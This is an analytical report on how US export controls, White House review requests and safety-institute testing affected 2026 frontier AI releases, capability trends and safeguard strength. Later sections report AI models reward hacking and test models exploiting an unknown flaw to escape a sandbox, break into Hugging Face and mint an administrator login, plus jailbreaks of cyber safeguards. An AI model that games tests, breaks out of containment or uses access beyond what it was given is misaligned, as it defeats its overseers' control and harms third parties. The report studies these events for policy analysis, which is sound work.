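At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and it reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone that evening.

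The directive gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about who had been unreasonable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A White House official told Politico, in remarks quoted by the Atlantic Council, that the controls were "a last resort" and that officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since officials might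 well have pleaded for hours without putting anything in writing.

The restrictions ended in stages:

- On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations.
- On 30 June, it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

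The June directive may also have slowed Anthropic's research, which pre-release testing seldom does. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in the spring, its staff kept using it. But the June directive covered the company's foreign employees, so they couldn't legally use its best models in their work. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the effect on its research.

### How dangerous was Fable 5?

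Anthropic tried the task from Amazon's report on other models. Many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred outside cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter against the order. They argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but not uniquely good.

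Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said in an interview that Anthropic was partly to blame for the trouble (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). He said Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, but that Anthropic had made it sound far ahead of every other model.

The government had a better argument for the controls than the Amazon report. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so anyone who fully bypassed them would have one of the best hacking tools in the world. The Amazon researchers hadn't done that, but they had found a gap within days of the launch, and somebody else might find a wider one. An official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had secured its own systems, which could happen within weeks. The June executive order had given federal agencies until 2 July to start strengthening their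 cyber defences, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls two days before the deadline. The timing fits the official's explanation, but the government hasn't said this was why it lifted them.

However, the government had been much more relaxed about worse findings. UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, yet the government did not order OpenAI to withdraw the model, which was released in April. Fable's underlying model was more capable, which justifies some extra caution. But a narrow bypass that gave users only what weaker models could already produce seems a poor reason to recall a product used by, in Anthropic's words, "hundreds of millions of people".

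The new classifier also made the product slightly worse for ordinary users, because it blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. In return, it protects against something other models could already do. If the 19 days made anyone much safer, it was probably because defenders used the time to fix their systems.

### GPT-5.6

The next case was less abrupt. On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. By the next day, two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the one for science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a few partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

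A source told Axios that the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't turn them into a complete working attack by itself.

On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

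CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. By Tuesday 7 July the administration had approved a broad launch, a source told Axios in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on Thursday 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

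This is a rare case in which the company revealed the date it would otherwise have chosen. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman's 26 June post, which said the model was launching that day in a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". If the open access launch was planned for that day, the public release was delayed by 13 days.

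It is harder to say how much of the delay was due to CAISI's tests. The testing must have taken some of the time, and so did the meetings. But OpenAI had been showing the administration the model's abilities since before Anthropic lost access to Fable on 12 June. If CAISI had started full testing then, it would have had at least two weeks before the planned launch. The tests could delay the release only because officials wanted the results first and OpenAI agreed to wait.

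The extra time may have made the model safer. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with the government (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*), but he didn't say what they were. They could range from important new safeguards to changes in the launch plan.

### Altman's objection, and the White House's reply

Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he objected to officials choosing which customers got the model first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. On the day of the general release, he called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and said he expected the next launch to go much more smoothly.

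His distinction is useful because a tester needs to know about hacking and biology, but an official who picks the first 20 customers is also deciding which businesses get an advantage over their competitors. A bank left off the list has to defend itself without the new model until the preview ends, even if a competing bank has access. There is a security case for limiting early access to people who will use the model for defence, but a company can make that choice too, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

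The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases. The official said that the June order bars mandatory licensing and that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

This was probably true of GPT-5.6 in a legal sense, because nobody ordered OpenAI to wait. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI felt free to refuse. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause a release, and when Anthropic didn't, the Commerce Department forced its models off the market. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back a similar model.

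### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, thinks this amounts to a licensing system, though no single step created it. In his view, the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when a company may release a model to the public. He also sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer, so he considers the framework voluntary in name only.

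Others reached the same conclusion for different reasons. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argued that GPT-5.6 settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Transformer called the Fable order the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the model was in use. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

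Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. He objects to one president being able to use this power alone and in secret. He imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

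Anthropic's history with the administration makes this worry more concrete. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was fighting the decision in court. When the Commerce Department then acted against Fable, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the reason was security or retaliation. A published finding from CAISI would have helped, even without the technical details.

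However, there are two reasons to be careful about the word "licensing". OpenAI had been working with the administration before the order against Anthropic, so it might have agreed to a short preview anyway. The administration also seemed to change direction in September. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order with the White House accord of 29 September, under which companies would mostly police themselves. On 3 December the six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Commerce Department still has the power to do the same thing again.

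Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Delays of 13 and 19 days are too short to do much of either by themselves, but the effect on trust could last longer. Hendrix reported alarm in foreign capitals about relying on American AI that Washington might switch off. A foreign company that builds its product on Fable now has to plan for suddenly losing access to it.

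### The secret framework

The process that the June order had called for was ready by its 1 August deadline. Officials explained it to a group of companies at the White House on 4 August and told them they didn't plan to publish it. The group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

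Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Several officials from different parts of the administration take part in the review, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

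Reviewing a nearly finished model makes sense because results from an early version may not apply to the final one, but it makes a delay much more likely. Suppose a model will be ready to launch on 1 October. If the company hands it over that day and the government takes its full 30 days, the trusted partners get it on 31 October, 30 days late. If the company could instead hand over a close-to-final version on 10 September, the review would end on 10 October and the delay would be 9 days.

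Axios reported another rule, under which "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review and the company would store the models in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Nolan took this to mean that a company's staff would lose some or all of their access to the model. If she is right and officials apply the rule strictly, a 30-day review could slow work on the next model as well as the launch of this one. The rule would also address a real risk, since models can do damage inside a company before release. Its effect depends on what "limited" means, which only people who have seen the framework know.

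Even companies that saw the final version of the White House's AI framework may not remember its details. The White House didn't let them photograph or scan it, so they had to rely on memory, according to Axios in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that other companies worried that firms that hadn't been briefed wouldn't opt in because they didn't know enough about the scheme.

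The White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of these briefings. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that keeping it secret entrenched the biggest companies, while everyone else had to work without knowing what was in it.

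The framework could help or hurt open-source developers. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, so their developers face fewer obstacles than OpenAI does. But some of these developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". The exclusion also means the framework doesn't cover the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies whose releases worry Washington most.

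Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies for them on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement about the request later that month.

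On 30 October the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

Some secrecy makes sense, because a published list of the NSA's hacking tests would help companies train models to pass them and could teach criminals something too. But it is hard to see why the length of a review, the rules for choosing partners or the way to appeal would need to be secret. The Atlantic Council makes a similar point about the threshold for restricting a model, writing that "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around". In October Conner was still asking basic questions in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), including whether the framework stops companies from sharing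 models with foreign governments, which matters a great deal to UK AISI.

### Releases after the summer

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was also late, but OpenAI chose the delay itself. It slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company also had to rebuild some of its safety tools after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which delayed the launch by several weeks, according to Newsbricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived*. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September for a limited group of organisations and planned to open it to paying customers within days.

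In late September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to the wider industry push for slower development.

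These two decisions probably held models back for longer than the government's request did in June. The Astra delay lasted several weeks, compared with 13 days for GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.1 Astra missed its launch altogether. OpenAI may have been partly trying to avoid another intervention, so the government could have influenced the timing without asking for anything. But the reasons OpenAI gave, which concerned its own tests and accident, seem enough to explain the decisions.

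It is less clear whether Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out later than planned. All three launched in the autumn under the secret framework, under which a company could spend up to 30 days in review without outsiders noticing. The companies could settle the question by revealing their original plans, as Altman did in June.

### What CAISI's tests changed

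The table separates the decisions from the tests.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided | Known part of government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline | Commerce Department | Testers had found no universal jailbreak before launch |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations | US government | None reported |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 began as a limited preview | White House offices asked, OpenAI agreed | CAISI tested it during the preview |
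| 1 July | Fable 5 returned | Commerce Department lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 became generally available | OpenAI, after a go-ahead that the White House denies giving | CAISI's tests came first |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra began a phased launch, several weeks late | OpenAI | None reported as a cause of the delay |
| Late September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None reported as a cause |

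The Fable case is good evidence that the government doesn't need to test a model in order to restrict it. The government had taken part in the tests before launch, and those tests had gone well for Anthropic. The Commerce Department then acted on a report from Amazon. If CAISI had never existed, Amazon's researchers could still have found the bypass and Lutnick could still have signed the order.

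CAISI's work may even have shortened the shutdown. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Before lifting a restriction, a government needs someone it trusts to confirm that the problem is fixed, and Anthropic could hardly do that itself. CAISI hasn't published its results, so the evidence for its role is Anthropic's account, and the political negotiations may have mattered more.

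Testing and restriction are harder to separate in the case of GPT-5.6, because CAISI ran its tests while OpenAI was waiting to launch. The same tests would have caused no delay if they had finished by 26 June, or if officials had been content for OpenAI to launch before the results came in. Critics who fear that testing will turn into licensing can fairly point to this case, because one request from the White House turned a voluntary test into something OpenAI had to finish before launch.

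The Atlantic Council proposes dividing the work more clearly. CAISI would review models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. Congress would require evidence of broad, ongoing harm before an emergency order, and each order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The Fable order would probably have failed under those rules, since Amazon's report described a bypass, not ongoing harm.

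But this would also make CAISI's findings riskier for the companies that help it. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that companies may stop sharing information if it can lead to an enforcement order. The Council suggests that the thresholds for review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. That would be difficult, because CAISI's best information about safeguards comes from the companies. In June Anthropic promised the government more early access, including to the safeguards on future models, but it did so while trying to get its products back on the market.

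## Has AI progress slowed, and have models become safer?

The best released models improved faster as testing by the institutes spread, so testing probably did not slow frontier AI a great deal. It is harder to say whether the models became safer, because some companies' safeguards got much stronger while their models became far better at hacking.

### The pace of released models

The research group Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The record score rose by about 6 points a year until the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, the record has risen by about 14 points a year.

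UK AISI also saw progress speed up. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch's index to 174 (Globaia's chart of Epoch's data). The trend pointed to 168, so the record came about five months early. The score was also at the very top of the range where Epoch expected 90% of new records to fall, so Fable could be an unusually good model rather than the start of a faster trend. GPT-6.2 Astra matched the score within weeks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. UK AISI had tested both models before release (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*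 reports the test of Fable).

This is strong evidence against a large slowdown. If testing had halved the pace, progress without it would have been 28 points a year, nearly five times the rate before reasoning models.

### Delays too small to show up

A short delay hardly moves the index. At 14 points a year, holding back a record-breaking model lowers the record on a given day by this much:

| Length of delay | Example | Effect on the index |
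|---|---|---|
| 7 days | A short test on the critical path | 0.3 points |
| 13 days | GPT-5.6's wait in June and July 2026 | 0.5 points |
| 19 days | Fable 5's time offline | 0.7 points |
| 30 days | The longest review under the June order | 1.2 points |

Epoch's margin of error for a single recent model is about 3 points either way, which swamps all of these.

The slope of the trend wouldn't reveal a steady delay either. If every model came out a week late, the line would move a week to the right and still rise by 14 points a year. The delay would have to grow by about four weeks every year to cut the slope to 13 points a year.

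The two restrictions of summer 2026 didn't affect the record scores. Epoch dates Fable 5 to 9 June, its original release, so its 19 days offline don't count. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, below Fable 5's 162.5, so it wouldn't have set a record even if OpenAI had launched it on time.

At the end of August, Fable 5 still held the record, which was 2.5 points below the trend. An observer could then have blamed the government for a slowdown. By mid-November the record was 6 points above the trend, and by the same reasoning the observer would have credited the government with speeding AI up.

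Reasoning models explain the longer acceleration much better than the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024. The timing is just as misleading here, because the pace of progress more than doubled a month after the companies signed.

Comparing American companies with Chinese ones is a little more informative, because Chinese companies aren't part of the American testing agreements. If testing were holding American models back, Chinese models should be catching up. According to Epoch's figures, they hadn't narrowed the gap as of summer 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points behind the best American model in January 2025. The gap was briefly almost 11 points in April 2026, and Kimi K3 was 5 points behind in July 2026.

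The gap did narrow in hacking, however. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. That change of two or three months is far longer than any delay the institutes are likely to have caused. Access to chips and the speed at which developers copy each other's methods could easily matter more than such a delay.

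### Models missing from the index

Epoch's index covers only the models Epoch can test, so it is a poor guide to what companies have built but not released publicly. Its September 2026 list omits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since February. It also can't include GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI pulled in the autumn. Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, attributes the withdrawal to alignment failures, meaning that the model didn't reliably behave as its developers intended.

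The index could therefore mislead in either direction. If companies waited longer to release finished models while their researchers kept using them, the record would rise more slowly even though research hadn't slowed. If AI began to speed up research inside the companies, the public record might not show it for months.

OpenAI has published a measure of how well successive base models, the raw models that companies later train into products, predict text. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI suggested that such a measure could help people track progress and control its pace. If several companies published it regularly, outsiders could at least check whether research slowed when releases did.

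### Stronger safeguards at some companies

The best evidence on safeguards up to 2025 comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of tests of more than 30 models.

Its most striking result compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Getting around the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. A novice would presumably have needed far longer.

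But this compares only two models, in one of the areas companies defend best. UK AISI doesn't name the models or say whether the same company made both. If different companies made them, part of the gap may reflect differences between the companies rather than six months of progress.

Safeguards differed greatly even among models released at about the same time. Simple tricks that anyone could look up broke some, while others withstood specialists' attacks for many hours. The same model was often much easier to break on other subjects than on biology. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

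More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in test scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them.

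In the spring 2025 competition, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Every model failed at least once in every category, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

Progress since then has been uneven. UK AISI still broke the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 within hours. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

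The gain is large against an attacker who tries once, but smaller against one who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with over 99% against the older model. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can ban people who keep trying, so these figures are only a rough guide.

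### Far better hackers

Better safeguards don't make a model safer overall if the harm it can do grows faster than the safeguards improve. For example, if safeguards halve the number of successful misuses but the average misuse does three times as much damage, total harm rises by half.

UK AISI's results from December 2026 suggest how fast the danger is growing, at least in hacking. The institute tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The network has separate sections for office work, management and research, and the models had to take control of the research section, starting with no passwords. Unlike earlier simulations, this one had no planted way in, and the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

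GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never succeeded. The Astra models devised and tested their own ideas for breaking in and built tools when they needed them, which UK AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier simulations.

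The institute switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security notes that a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was also off, and that the network had no cloud services, which most real companies use. The router error described earlier also gave the models a head start. The result therefore shows how much a model could do if someone got past its safeguards and it met little resistance, not that Astra could break into any well-defended company.

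It is still bad news, because other developers will probably catch up. UK AISI thinks open-weight models could have comparable hacking abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. People who download such a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and ignore its other protections.

The test did help people outside the AI companies. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, asked them to reassess their defences.

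### Cheating

A model can also be unsafe when nobody is trying to misuse it. In early December 2026, Gray Swan, a security startup, launched a public tracker of how AI agents behave. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

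Gray Swan thinks companies should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero. In a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, it points out that agents face temptations to cheat many times a day. An agent that faced 50 a day and cheated 0.8% of the time would cheat about once every two and a half days.

The rates depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11%, the lowest of the models it ranked, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Grok reached 78%, and Gemini and DeepSeek 75%. Both tests found very large differences between companies, but a gap of a few points is a weak reason for a company to choose one model over another.

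### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious safety failure at an AI company in 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. The models had no direct internet access, but they got online by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that the models were trying to cheat on the test.

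The test escape affected more organisations than OpenAI first reported. The models had also entered customers' systems at other AI infrastructure services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's investigation also found that training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. In a separate testing run, an internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra used a signing key left behind by earlier agents to create an administrator login for itself.

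Pre-release testing was badly placed to prevent this. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. Government tests done before a launch can't catch problems in a model that the company doesn't plan to launch. The safeguards that the institutes had long been attacking and helping to repair were also partly switched off, as is normal in a capability evaluation.

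The incident did lead to changes. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was monitoring everything its agents did, including their written reasoning, and required new models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. Even so, Astra did worse than its predecessors in UK AISI's September simulations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real unauthorised attack during UK AISI's testing.

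### Who gets the credit

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that UK AISI's work with companies "strengthens safeguards in real systems". The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic support this claim in particular cases. But the general improvement in safeguards doesn't show how much the institutes contributed, because too much else changed at the same time.

Companies were doing a lot of safety work of their own. UK AISI's report links progress in safeguards to new training methods, new monitoring systems and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks. The institutes helped directly with the jailbreak work and tested some of the monitoring systems, but the companies would surely have done much of this work without them.

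Competition may have pushed in the same direction. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts has reason to prefer one that doesn't cheat, and Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. The law had changed too. In July 2026, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that Meta had published a safety evaluation nearly as good as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and that Grok 4.5's release may have broken SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. Meta might have improved because of the law, its rivals, or reasons of its own.

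Comparing companies gives only weak evidence of the institutes' effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked most closely with the institutes, and their models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test. But a company that cares more about safety will probably both invite more outside testers and train its models more carefully, so companies that work with more testers would tend to have safer models even if the testers achieved nothing.

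Google doesn't fit the pattern. It was the first company to let UK AISI test a model before release, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst cheating rate of all. On another of Gray Swan's tests, which hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers succeeded within 15 tries 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the worst model, from Nvidia. These opposite results suggest that Google's relationship with UK AISI had little to do with either.

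### How to measure the institutes' effect

One approach is to compare companies that had just started working with an institute with companies that were already doing so. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their American agreements in May 2026. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skilled team needed two hours to break these newcomers' safeguards before they joined and six hours a year later, while the time for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already working with the institute, rose from five hours to seven. The newcomers' time rose by four hours and the others' by two, so the estimate of the institute's effect would be the difference of two hours.

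This requires somebody to attack every company's safeguards in the same way. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a similar test, which measures how much it costs to jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions. But with only a handful of companies, one new safety team or one accident like OpenAI's could produce the whole difference.

Choosing at random which models an institute tests would make a comparison of tested and untested models fairer. Even then, if an outside team could break 60% of untested models and 30% of tested ones, researchers would need about 40 models in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In two and a half years, the institutes tested about a dozen named frontier models before release.

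A better experiment would divide the risks within a single model. Suppose a company lists 40 kinds of harmful request and gives a randomly chosen 20 to the institute to test. Private testers work on the other 20 for the same length of time. The company fixes the problems either team finds, and then a third team, which doesn't know who tested what, attacks all 40.

If the third team succeeds with 12 of the kinds the private testers covered and only 3 of those the institute covered, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The company's attitude, the law and the model's capability couldn't explain it either, because they were the same for both halves. The experiment would also measure what a government tester adds to the private ones a company can already hire, which is the most useful thing to know.

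The experiment's main weakness is universal jailbreaks. If the institute finds one and the company blocks it, the fix also protects the private testers' half, so the experiment would tend to understate how much either team helped.

A simpler version is to count the flaws an outside team finds before and after government access. The team attacks the safeguards for a fixed number of hours, then tries again for the same number of hours after the institute has done its work and the company has made repairs. The team would also need to run both rounds of attacks over a similar period without the institute, to separate the institute's contribution from the company's ordinary improvements.

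Companies would have to leave time for the second attack. After GPT-5.5 launched, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked. The company could run the experiment on a prototype months before launch, when a few extra days of testing wouldn't delay the release.

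## How the British and American institutes compare

UK AISI is better equipped than CAISI to help companies without delaying their launches. It has several times CAISI's money and staff, and it publishes much of what it learns. But it mostly tests American models, and in September 2026 the US government reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to make it wait before testing theirs.

### Money and staff

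CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, while models became more capable and tests took longer.

Transformer put the funding ratio at nearly six to one, because it counted a federal technology loan that raises CAISI's funding this year to about $15 million. Either ratio implies a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) mentions £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, presumably over several years.

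The two countries' testing capacity probably differs less than the institutes' budgets do. UK AISI spends some of its money on grants to outside researchers. Its staff is more than three times the size of CAISI's, a smaller gap than the one in funding. The NSA also has its own classified cyber tests, which CAISI's budget doesn't cover. CAISI's staff are also very good, and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

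A small staff matters most when several models need testing at once. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. Suppose each model needs a two-week test that occupies a whole team. An institute with three teams would finish all the tests in two weeks, but one with a single team would need six, so the last model would launch either a month later or untested.

Transformer noted that the companies' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is some evidence that UK AISI's extra money helps. But CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws in 2025 on its usual budget of $10 million, and companies may not be free to describe findings from classified tests.

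CAISI may get more money from a bill that would establish it in law and provide $20 million a year, the most that House spending rules currently allow. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, which would put its budget slightly above the British institute's. Hiring would still be difficult, because experts can easily earn more at the companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress in July that he wanted them to come for "tours of duty". That could work well for testing, where recent experience inside a company is valuable, but testers who expect to return to the industry may be reluctant to annoy future employers.

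### Directors and the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that the administration's dislike of the company was part of the reason. Chris Fall took over but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

Britain's institute has changed directors too. Ilott was in charge in late 2024, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ became interim director in September 2025, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. These changes don't seem to have interrupted its work much.

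CAISI's lack of a permanent director probably affects its daily testing less than its disputes with the rest of government. If another office wants a longer review than the testers need, someone senior has to object, and an acting director with a second job is badly placed to do that.

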